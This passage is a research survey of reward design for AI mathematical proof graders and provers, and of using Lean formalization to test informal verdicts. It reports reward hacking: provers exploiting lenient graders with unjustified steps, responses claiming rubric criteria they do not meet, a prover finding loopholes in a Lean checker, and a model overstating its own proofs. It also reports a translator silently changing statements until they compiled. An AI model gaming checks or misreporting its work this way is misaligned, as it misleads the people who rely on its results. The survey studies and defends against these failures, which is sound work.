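This reward does not depend on the grader's reasons. For example, a grader earns full reward for giving 0 to the student proof that jumps from n · n = 3x to "3 divides n", even if its reason is that "n² might not be a multiple of 3". That reason is wrong, because the theorem assumes that n² is a multiple of 3. Such a grader is hard to trust, and a prover would waste effort trying to fix the faults it reports.

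Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification to the training. Experts scored a set of the grader's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults were real and justified the grader's mark. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these scores. The grader's reward was then the accuracy reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct mark supported only by an invented fault could receive no reward.

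With meta-verification, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while the accuracy of the marks stayed the same. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the quality, so some of the improvement may come from the grader learning to write analyses that this particular model accepts.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues noticed that a prover asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They made the assessment part of the reward:

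reward = 0.76 × (grader's mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of its reasons)

Accuracy is again 1 minus the absolute difference between two marks, here the prover's mark for its own proof and the grader's mark. The last factor is the meta-verification score, and a response in the wrong format gets a reward of 0. The table assumes that the reasons get full marks.

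| Proof | Grader's mark | Prover's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| Minor errors, honestly described | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| Fatal error, honestly described | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Fatal error, falsely called perfect | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Fatal error that the grader misses, called perfect | 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| Fatal error that the grader misses, honestly described | 1 | 0 | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |

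When the grader finds the error, the prover earns 0.24 if it admits the error and nothing if it denies it. A valid proof earns about four times as much as an admission, so the prover has little reason to give up early.

The last two rows show the scheme's weakness, which is that it rewards agreement with the grader rather than with the truth. When the grader misses an error, the prover loses 0.24 by admitting it. The prover's prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", but this is true only for errors the grader can find.

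### Labels without experts

As a prover improves, its remaining errors become harder to spot, and the grader needs new marked proofs to keep up. Training therefore alternated between the grader and the prover. Experts at first marked the new proofs with the help of several machine-written analyses of each. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The grader analyzes each proof several times independently.
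2. When an analysis reports faults, the meta-verifier judges it several times, and a majority has to confirm the faults.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark pass this test, the proof gets that mark.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1.
5. The procedure discards any other proof or refers it to an expert.

This resembles the pessimistic rule, with meta-verification to guard against false alarms. A model can learn from labels it produced itself because several analyses together find more errors than a single pass. Training on those labels can teach the grader to catch such errors more often on the first attempt.

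But a proof with a flaw that no analysis catches gets the label 1, which trains the grader to accept such proofs. The procedure can make the grader more reliable at finding errors it sometimes catches, but cannot teach it to find those it always misses. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

### What experts marked and what only the grader marked

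Experts gave DeepSeekMath-V2 full marks on five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO, or 35 out of 42. It earned 73.8% of the marks on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts also marked its proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the version of Gemini Deep Think that won gold at the 2025 IMO on the easier half of the set and came close to it on the harder half.

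These marks don't depend on the model's own grader, so they are strong evidence that the whole system can write valid proofs. They are weaker evidence of what the prover can do alone, because the experts saw only the highest-scoring proof for each contest problem. To produce it, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

Only DeepSeekMath-V2's own grader marked its other results. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO Shortlist, its scores rose as it revised its proofs. In both cases, a majority of the final grader's verdicts decided whether a proof was correct. DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained against earlier versions of that grader and the other two models had not, so it would benefit from any errors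 that both the earlier and final versions miss.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from another team, reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored DeepSeekMath-V2's IMO-ProofBench proofs within four points of the human rating. This offers limited reassurance because, according to *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was itself trained on proof rewards in the style of DeepSeekMath-V2.

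### QED-Nano and its marking schemes

QED-Nano has 4 billion parameters, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeekMath-V2. It first learned to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, including some incorrect ones. It then trained by reinforcement learning on problems from a set of about 5,000, making 16 attempts at each problem.

Its grader had a marking scheme for every problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes in the 0-to-7 format that Ma and colleagues had developed, so that partly successful proofs could earn partial credit. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B applied them, because training requires thousands of marks quickly. On 438 solutions with human marks, its relative marks were off by an average of 1.21 points with strict instructions to follow the scheme and 1.43 with flexible ones. In a separate test, adding a reference solution made the grader slightly less accurate, so the team left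 references out.

The table gives scores in percent for a single attempt.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | Problems with a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro marked the proofs in this table. Using a different model from the training grader is a useful precaution, but Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the training schemes. Reinforcement learning added almost 12 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench. The training schemes and grading prompt came from the ProofBench project, so part of the ProofBench gain may come from fitting that style of marking. The ten-point gain on problems with a final answer is more convincing, because a wrong answer is marked wrong however persuasive the argument is.

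The team also had an experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs to check for reward hacking. The evaluator found no clear evidence of it and agreed with Gemini on most problems, but wrote in several notes that the grader or its marking scheme was too generous. The largest disagreement was over Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, where Gemini gave 7 and the evaluator gave 0. The proof first uses D for a point, then redefines it as γ² + Δ², and later treats D² as γ² + Δ². It also skips major calculations, including one simplification described as straightforward "though lengthy".

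*QED-Nano* does not describe this as deliberate hacking, since other models tried similar approaches. But if the training grader also accepts long calculations with missing steps, training will produce more of them, whether or not it is deliberate.

Another proof needed the function arctanh to be convex between −1 and 1, which requires its second derivative never to be negative there. The proof mistakenly used the first derivative, 1/(1 − x²), which is always positive on that interval, as the second. The actual second derivative is negative when x is negative. The model's own checking step missed the error, but the evaluator gave the proof 0.

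The human check was not fully independent either. For one long geometry proof, the evaluator decided to "simply trust the LLM judge that it is correct".

### Two larger systems from 2026

Li and colleagues first trained SU-01, their 30-billion-parameter model, on problems with checkable answers. In the next stage, they used DeepSeekMath-V2 as a fixed grader, which read each full solution and gave it 1 or 0. Before grading, a program replaced malformed or highly repetitive outputs with a standard fallback answer, so that SU-01 could not gain marks by confusing the grader.

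During this stage, the score on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench rose from 25.2% to 38.1%, while accuracy on final answers barely changed (77.2% to 77.5%). A model marked these proofs, so the improvement could include some exploitation of weaknesses in model grading. Li and colleagues also made two other changes at this stage, so the improvement can't be credited to the grader alone. They trained the prover to repair its failed proofs, and they saved rare successes, where the grader had accepted only one attempt at a problem, to reuse in later training. Such successes are valuable if real, but accepted proofs are least trustworthy on problems that the prover almost never solves.

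SU-01 wrote its contest proofs by repeatedly checking and revising its work. Experts gave the proofs 35 out of 42 on each of the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USAMO.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design to train a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, but dropped the self-assessment. They lowered its weight from 0.24 to 0 and raised the proof score's weight from 0.76 to 1, so the reward did not penalize the prover for falsely claiming that a proof was perfect. At the contest, a panel of two trained versions of the model checked the proofs instead.

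Training made these versions much stricter graders. The table comes from a test on 300 mostly difficult proofs, which used the verdict of an outside jury of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as the standard. A proof had to pass every check.

| Grader | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| After reinforcement learning on proof writing, 8 checks | 12.4% | 64.2% |
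| After imitating another model's proofs and gradings, 8 checks | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, 16 checks | 1.1% | 81.3% |

Rejecting four out of five valid proofs would be unacceptable for an examiner, but in a search it mostly causes delay, because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision. The search ends when a proof is accepted.

The system officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold threshold. Its internal grader had estimated about 32, and so did the outside jury when it graded the proofs later. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, for which the official markers gave one point each. The jury had played no part in training, so Moshkov and colleagues suspect a weakness common to model graders rather than one specific to their own grader.

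One of the 25 proofs that the panel accepted in the 300-proof test wrongly assumed that columns could be rearranged without changing the problem. The jury gave it 0, but all 24 checks by the starting model and the two trained versions had missed the error and given it full marks. SU-01 made a similar mistake on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and column of a grid. Swapping columns still leaves one uncovered square in each row and column, but it can break a rectangle into pieces.

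### When the reward rises and quality does not

The two-point gap at the IMO is a difference between marks for a finished system. To measure exploitation directly, researchers need trusted marks at successive stages of training. Paying experts to mark proofs at every stage is expensive, so most measurements come from tasks where a program can check the answer.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment with grade-school word problems. A small language model, given the correct answer in its prompt, scored each response from 1 to 5. The score rose sharply during training, but accuracy on test problems peaked early.

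*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found the same pattern on mathematics tasks when a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model trained against a weaker judge, Flash Lite. The model soon found the judge's systematic errors, and its real performance got worse. According to the paper, the problem grows when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. QED-Nano's developers had some justification for accepting the opposite trade-off, since their small grader was still larger than their prover.

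Models can also learn to exploit marking schemes. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports this for training on a range of written tasks. As training went on, responses increasingly claimed to meet the criteria without giving the derivation or explanation the task required, and the grader could still give them high marks. The marks fell when a model regraded the suspicious responses with instructions not to reward such claims alone. A proof containing the sentence "we have now verified all cases" without the verification would exploit the same weakness.

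The grading scheme can also contain a loophole. The scheme used to evaluate QED-Nano on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO gave a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, which the evaluator thought far too trivial to earn anything. If a training scheme contained such an item, a prover could earn a point on every similar problem without making progress.

A prover can also learn to cheat when a computer checks its proofs, but the cheating is easier to fix. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the pass rate for proofs in Lean jumped around the 80th training step because the prover had found loopholes in the checking procedure. The developers wrote a program to detect the constructions that exploited these loopholes, resumed training from that step and suppressed the cheating. Nobody can write a comparable program to detect every step that an informal proof asserts without justification.

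### Why the training record cannot reveal the problem

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyzed a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and also some incorrect ones, which they call accepted errors. The reward depends only on p, the share of answers accepted. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers at first and a quarter of these are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 80% but half of the accepted answers are now wrong, the reward rises even though the share of correct answers falls to 40%.

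In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

Wrong answers that the grader accepts contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so they reinforce themselves more as they become more common. The changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones may favor these accepted errors even more than correct answers. In proofs, learning a polished style could have this effect. But these changes can also work against accepted errors, sometimes strongly enough to reverse their growth.

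Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell from the training record alone whether all the accepted answers are correct. With the same prover and checker, the rewards are the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

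These proofs are consistent with any definition of correctness that fits the checker's verdicts. Mathematicians aren't limited to those verdicts, because they can read an accepted proof and find the error. Rising rewards during proof training therefore can't replace having mathematicians read the proofs.

Moya and colleagues tested their analysis on a toy task, not on proofs. A small language model had to replace a row of digits according to given rules, but the checker examined only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model first trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepts and 40% answers that it rejects. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but 2.2% were correct.

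The task made cheating unusually easy, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often it happens in proof training. Unlike this checker, proof graders reject many valid proofs. The experiment does show how completely the reward can fail to reflect a collapse.

### Defenses and the evidence for them

One defense limits how far training can change the prover, commonly by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. Gradient regularization instead favors versions of the model whose reward changes little under small adjustments. In the experiment with word problems, both methods prevented excessive exploitation, and gradient regularization gave the better final accuracy. But in a simulation by Moya and colleagues, accepted errors still grew under gradient regularization. QED-Nano used no penalty for moving away from its starting point.

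Fresh expert labels address the cause more directly, but a grader may learn less from them than hoped. Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model grader on human-graded proofs. The grader's verdicts on whole proofs improved significantly, but the researchers think it mainly became better calibrated and learned to spot faults of style such as missing justifications. They suspect that better mathematical judgment would require more difficult proofs and longer training.

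How the reward uses the labels also matters. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes graders that are rewarded only for a correct final verdict, so they can invent faults and still earn the reward. Kong and colleagues trained a grader on about 2,000 expert annotations and avoided this problem by using a meta-verifier that compares each analysis with the expert's.

Retraining the grader as the prover improves, as DeepSeek did, should close loopholes before the prover relies on them heavily. The expert-marked contest results show that this can work, but Shao and colleagues don't compare it with training against a fixed grader, so it's unclear whether the retraining was necessary. SU-01 did well with a fixed grader, though its reinforcement learning lasted only 200 steps in total, which left the prover little time to learn to exploit the grader.

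A critic can also help the grader during training. In the debate experiment, a second model argued against the prover's answer before the weak judge decided. The judge stayed reliable throughout, and the prover reached a higher peak accuracy than it did without the critic. The paper warns that without constraints on the prover and critic, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

Marking schemes allow further precautions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a scheme before training begins, and describes another method that leaves out some criteria at random in each training step. The regrading in *OPD Before RL* requires the grader to quote the lines that earn each mark. This makes it harder for the grader to reward an empty claim, but it can still quote a false step and award marks for it.

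The strongest experimental results come from audits, in which someone determines whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues used audits of the digit task to steer each update away from wrong answers known to have been accepted, but removed the part of the correction that would have slowed the growth in acceptance. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% of answers on test prompts were correct, compared with 95.2% when a quarter were audited.

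Auditing proofs requires experts, whereas a program can audit digits for free. Moshkov and colleagues used 2,048 attempts in each training step. If the grader accepted half of them, experts would have to grade 256 proofs per step to audit a quarter of the accepted attempts. Labs are unlikely to pay for that over hundreds of steps, and Moya and colleagues did not test whether much sparser audits would still correct the training.

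Occasional audits could at least detect the problem. If experts check 60 randomly chosen accepted proofs and find no errors, probably fewer than 5% of all accepted proofs are wrong, because at a higher error rate a sample of 60 would contain no wrong proofs less than one time in 20. This assumes that the experts find every error, but the judges of the Open Proof Corpus misjudged about one proof in 20.

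## Using formal proofs to test informal verdicts

Expert audits are expensive, and experts make mistakes too. Another way to test a grader is to translate each informal proof into Lean, see whether Lean accepts it, and compare the result with the grader's verdict. Models can now do much of this translation, called autoformalization. But Lean checks the translation rather than the informal proof the grader read, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the grader is wrong.

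### What Lean certifies

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms of Lean's logic. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) names three standard axioms that a finished proof may use. An unfinished proof can also compile, because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing argument. Lean records this as an extra axiom, so listing the axioms a theorem depends on shows that its proof is incomplete.

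The kernel cannot tell whether the statement says what its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains the problem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. One of his examples is Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem. In words, it reads:

> For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean only checks that a statement is well-typed.

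Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. In an extreme case, a theorem might be about a number that is both less than 3 and greater than 5. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it can be proved.

Buzzard therefore first asks whether a Lean file's main statement matches the informal theorem. This can be hard even for experts to check, because a statement may depend on very long definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the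 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

He then asks whether the code compiles. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and his own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to make any claims about the proof until he could compile it, which he did on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

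A careful checker also lists the axioms and runs the proof through an independently written kernel, since Lean's kernel has had a bug that undermined its guarantee. Fukui (2026) says in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that people did all this for the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The first question matters most for AI-written papers that come "with Lean code". Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release, Buzzard counts around 38, or 13%, whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A test of graders should treat such a paper as having no formal verdict on its main theorem, rather than as verified or refuted.

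### How statements get mistranslated

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of conjectures stated in Lean, sorts mistranslations by cause. The translator may misread Lean's syntax, forget how Lean represents numbers, leave out a hypothesis or miss a convention that every expert takes for granted. Sometimes the source text already contained the error, or later papers introduced it when they repeated the statement.

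The formalization of a 2017 Putnam competition problem went wrong in two of these ways. The problem concerns a series f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …, where every coefficient is 0 or 1, and asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational if f(2/3) = 3/2. The formal version contains "f 1/2", which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2.

Infinitely many of the coefficients must be 1, because a finite sum of powers of 2/3 can't have an even denominator. So f(1) is a sum of infinitely many ones, which Lean defines as 0. Solving the formal problem therefore means proving that 0 is irrational. *Maestro* (2026) describes an AI system that disproved this statement and 21 others from published benchmarks. Most of the errors were in the translation rather than the mathematics.

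Other mistranslations make the problem easier. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found formal problems that omitted part of the original, added a helpful assumption or covered only the nonnegative real numbers. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that translating agents often missed assumptions that a textbook states once and then relies on for many pages. When an agent inherited a wrong statement from an earlier agent, it tended to work around the mistake instead of fixing it.

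A faithful translation can later become unfaithful. One edit to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, changed the meaning of a definition that 26 theorems used in their statements. According to Che and colleagues, the text of the definition and the theorems stayed the same.

### Four possible combinations

| | Formalization succeeds | Formalization fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid text** | The expected result, if the statement is faithful | The translator lacked skill or time, the library lacked a definition, or the formal statement was false |
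| **Invalid text** | The translator repaired the argument, found another proof or proved an easier statement | The expected result, but it looks the same as a failure on a valid text |

The student argument that jumps from n · n = 3x to "3 divides n" shows how an invalid proof can lead to a successful formalization. Mathlib contains the fact that a prime dividing a power of a number also divides the number. A model translating the argument only has to cite this fact for Lean to accept the result. Lean has then verified the theorem, even though the student hasn't proved it.

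If the student had written 4 instead of 3, the formalization would fail. Lean could also prove the theorem's negation, using n = 2 as a counterexample. A formal disproof refutes the text if the formal statement is faithful to it, but a failed attempt to prove the statement is not enough to refute the text.

Models often fail to formalize valid proofs. In *FATE* (2025), experts studied models' attempts at advanced algebra problems in which the mathematics was correct but Lean rejected the code. DeepSeek-R1 made mistakes with Lean's syntax and type system in 70 of 71 such attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained for Lean, did so in 36 of 39. The models also cited library theorems that don't exist.

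A formal proof can depart from a text without repairing anything. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sometimes picks a different construction because Lean can handle it more easily. For instance, if a text takes C to be the larger of A and B, the agent might take C = A + B + 1. For nonnegative A and B, both choices are at least as large as A and B. But if the text mishandled the maximum later on, the formal proof would bypass the error.

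To certify a text, a formal proof would have to follow it closely. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) scores Lean versions of proofs from Euclid's *Elements* on how closely they follow the originals. The criteria cover whether the formal proof has the same objects, steps, structure and assumptions as the text and relies on the same earlier results. People and language models do the scoring, so testing a grader this way depends on other graders.

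Errors in formalization can make even a perfect grader look inaccurate. Suppose that 50 of 100 proofs are valid, and that formalization fails for 10 of the valid proofs but succeeds for 5 of the invalid ones because it silently repairs their errors. Lean then accepts 45 proofs and rejects 55. A grader that judges every text correctly would accept only 40 of those 45 and reject only 45 of those 55, so its true positive rate measured against Lean would be 89% and its true negative rate 82%.

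### How well models judge a translation

A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, but a model judge may still reject a Lean translation of it that compiles. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that translated 227 university-level statements from four textbooks into Lean. The agent used GPT-5.2 and could see Lean's error messages. Its code compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both accepted the translation for only 57.7%.

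Three people then reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but did not satisfy both judges. A majority found 54 of them unfaithful, which is 24% of all the statements. Lean's error messages greatly increased the number of translations that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the judges' test. When the only feedback is that the code doesn't compile, an agent can fix the error by changing what the code says.

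The judges' verdicts seem fairly good. Another system, Aristotle, produced 59 translations, which passed if they compiled and both judges accepted them. The result matched the reviewers' majority verdict in 54 cases. But the sample contained few hard cases. Only six translations compiled but were unfaithful according to the reviewers, and the judges accepted two.

The reviewers did not always agree with each other either. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of the translations. In one case they disagreed over whether a translation had stated a property that Lean's type system already guarantees.

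Newer models translate far better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it made itself in a single attempt without tools. Two other models reviewed the 54 rejections of the newer models' work and classified only 4 as real translation errors. If that is right, most of the remaining rejections are mistakes by GPT-5.2. However, one of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, so it was partly reviewing its own translations.

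Lean can also help a reader judge a statement. Che and colleagues built a tool that makes small changes to a statement and reports what happens. For example, n − m + m = n for natural numbers with m ≤ n. When the tool drops the condition, it finds a counterexample with n = 0 and m = 1, where the left side is 1 because Lean treats 0 − 1 as 0. The condition is therefore necessary. If the theorem had still held without it, or if the tool had found that the conditions contradicted each other, the reader would have had reason to suspect a mistranslation.

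In a test on 1,527 already labeled statements, 88% to 96% of those flagged by this kind of evidence were unfaithful. These figures don't show how many unfaithful statements the tool missed.

### Comparing graders with Lean

Few studies have scored informal graders against Lean's results. The closest is *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude models write proofs as numbered steps, pairing each sentence of prose with the Lean code for that step. The models received no feedback from Lean, so they could not use it to correct their errors.

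If all the code compiled and a second model judged that the prose matched the code, every step counted as correct. Otherwise, the first failing step and everything after it counted as incorrect. The second model tried to fix failures caused only by syntax and set aside proofs whose prose and code did not match.

Four commercial models then graded the prose of 200 proofs, half of them labeled correct. They had to classify every step, and they got a whole proof right between 71.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 80.3% (Claude Opus 5) of the time. In the first set of runs, all four made mistakes on the same 26 proofs.

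This could mean that the models share blind spots or that the labels are wrong. As a check, Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs from an earlier version of the collection without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. The researchers then removed the proofs that had failed for reasons specific to Lean. Two large classes of supposedly mathematical errors remained, and Claude had judged 13 of 30 sampled steps in each class to be sound.

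Claude Opus 5 is itself a model grader and may have missed some real errors, so these figures probably overstate the number of wrong labels. Still, the results fit the table of four combinations. A successful formalization, with a check that the prose matches the code, is strong evidence that the informal proof is correct, while a failed one is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

Even imperfect labels are useful for training. Training a small Qwen model on the Lean labels raised its balanced accuracy on the human-graded olympiad proofs in IMO-GradingBench from 53.8% to 66.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The same amount of training on human-labeled solutions to shorter problems raised it only to 57.0%.

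In the Ramanujan Challenge, a 2026 contest on formulas for constants such as π, many participants submitted a prose proof together with Lean or computer algebra code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians graded the prose and a Lean expert graded the Lean code, though the reviewers discussed their verdicts. Among submissions whose Lean code contained no assumed or missing proofs, 58% had correct and complete code, but only 49% had a correct prose proof. At least 9% of these submissions therefore had a correct formal proof but a faulty or incomplete prose proof. Some participants also submitted correct prose proofs without formal ones, including the first correct solutions to three of the eight main questions.

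The code was harder for three model graders to judge than the prose. They wrongly called work fully correct in 23.6% of their verdicts on code and 7.1% of their verdicts on prose. Much of this code was computer algebra, which has no kernel to check the logic. Lean does have one, but even when Lean code compiles, someone still has to decide whether it covers the whole theorem.

### Using Lean as evidence for a grader

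*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to help a model grader. It splits a proof into small steps and translates the doubtful ones into Lean. The steps have to be small because a prover that goes straight from a to c can miss a false claim b in between.

Another check scores how faithful each translation is. If the score is high enough, the system tries to prove either the step or its negation, depending on how suspicious the step looks. A proof of the negation counts against the text, and a failed attempt counts as inconclusive.

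| Grading method (GPT-5.4, 350 olympiad-style proofs) | Correct verdicts on whole proofs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model grading | 88.3% |
| Small steps, without Lean | 88.0% |
| Small steps, with Lean but relaxed faithfulness checks | 86.3% |
| Full system | 93.7% |

Evidence from Lean improved the verdicts only when the system filtered out unfaithful translations. Without strict filtering, accuracy was slightly lower than with no formal evidence, although the difference of two percentage points comes from only seven proofs. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote the proofs, and errors in newer models' proofs may be harder to isolate.

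### LeanSide and students' proofs

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built and tested a grader for an undergraduate linear algebra course. The grader relies on Lean for its verdicts. It divides a student's proof into small steps, turns each claim into a Lean lemma, tries to prove the lemma and reports the result in ordinary language. Students submitted 137 proofs in 23 study sessions. Experts who knew the course rated 1,038 steps correct, 117 wrong and four too ambiguous to judge.

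| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 1,038 | 117 |
| Unfaithful translation | 18 (2%) | 22 (19%) |
| Faithful translation | 1,020 | 95 |
| Faithful translation, but wrong verdict | 40 (4%) | 1 (1%) |

When the translation was faithful, the system accepted only one wrong step, which it misclassified as a restatement of a known fact and therefore didn't check. But wrong steps were much harder to translate faithfully than correct ones.

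In 12 cases, the translating model silently corrected a small error. For example, a student might omit a transpose and so multiply matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean can't express that product, so the model kept changing the statement until it compiled, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

Guo and colleagues measure accuracy only on steps that were translated faithfully, because the other verdicts are about something the student didn't write. But the mistranslated steps also matter to someone who wants a grade. If all 22 of the wrong steps that were altered in translation passed, the system rejected only 94 of the 117 wrong steps, or 80%.

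The system made most of its other mistakes by rejecting correct steps. Its prover was fast but fairly weak, and relied on lemmas that the researchers had prepared for the expected solutions, so it often failed on unusual approaches. It also failed when students did not state matrix dimensions that any human reader would infer.

These mistakes add up over a whole proof, which averaged about eight steps. Of the 56 fully correct proofs, the system marked 11 (20%) as containing an error and 4 (7%) as incomplete, so its true positive rate was 73%. Many of the model graders described earlier accept a larger share of valid proofs. A stronger prover should narrow the difference, but it might also more easily prove a student's unsupported claim by some other route.

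Because the system showed students its interpretation of each step, they recognized 83% of the translations that the experts considered unfaithful. A grader that marks finished scripts can't ask the author what a step was supposed to mean.

### What formalizing existing proofs has turned up

Formalization can also test verdicts that human readers have already given, and sometimes it confirms them. The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, were reportedly "99% certain" it was correct but could not check all the computations. As Fukui recounts, Hales and others completed a formal proof in 2014.

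In other cases, formalization finds mistakes that readers missed:

| Work | What formalization found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Published proof of an Erdős–Graham result | A gap in a central step of the main argument | All four target theorems now have formal proofs |
| Paper by Hölzl, Kleine and Stephan on relatives of the *abc* conjecture | Many errors and omissions | The formal version corrects all of them |
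| Source paper for a statement in the arXivLean benchmark | The statement itself was false | The maintainers removed it from the benchmark |
| Enomoto's paper on algebra, with mostly AI-written proofs | Gaps in two cases of the main result | A model repaired both |

*LeanMarathon* (2026), which revealed the gap in the Erdős–Graham proof, describes a team of AI agents that formalizes research papers. The agents had to correct 16 problems in their formal outline, most of which came from their own translation. In one case, they had stated an estimate under conditions so weak that it could reduce to 1 ≤ 0. So when a formalization gets stuck, someone has to determine whether the error is in the paper or the translation before blaming the paper's referees.

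Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, formalized the work of Hölzl and colleagues without using language models. The formal library also simplifies parts of the original proof. The false statement in arXivLean is the most serious of these cases, because no repair to the proof could have made the theorem true as written. The system described in *Maestro* proved the theorem's negation.

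The fourth case is the most relevant to model graders. In *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), Enomoto describes writing a paper with several AI models, three of which repeatedly reviewed the manuscript. GPT-5.6-Sol then formalized almost all of it. On the second day, the formalization revealed gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed in the arguments for two cases.

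Formalization exposed gaps in the argument that reviewers had overlooked. But in the first formal version, two parts of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that the paper didn't make. Lean accepted the proofs because they were correct under those assumptions, so finding the mismatch required comparing the formal statements with the manuscript. Further work removed the assumptions a day later.

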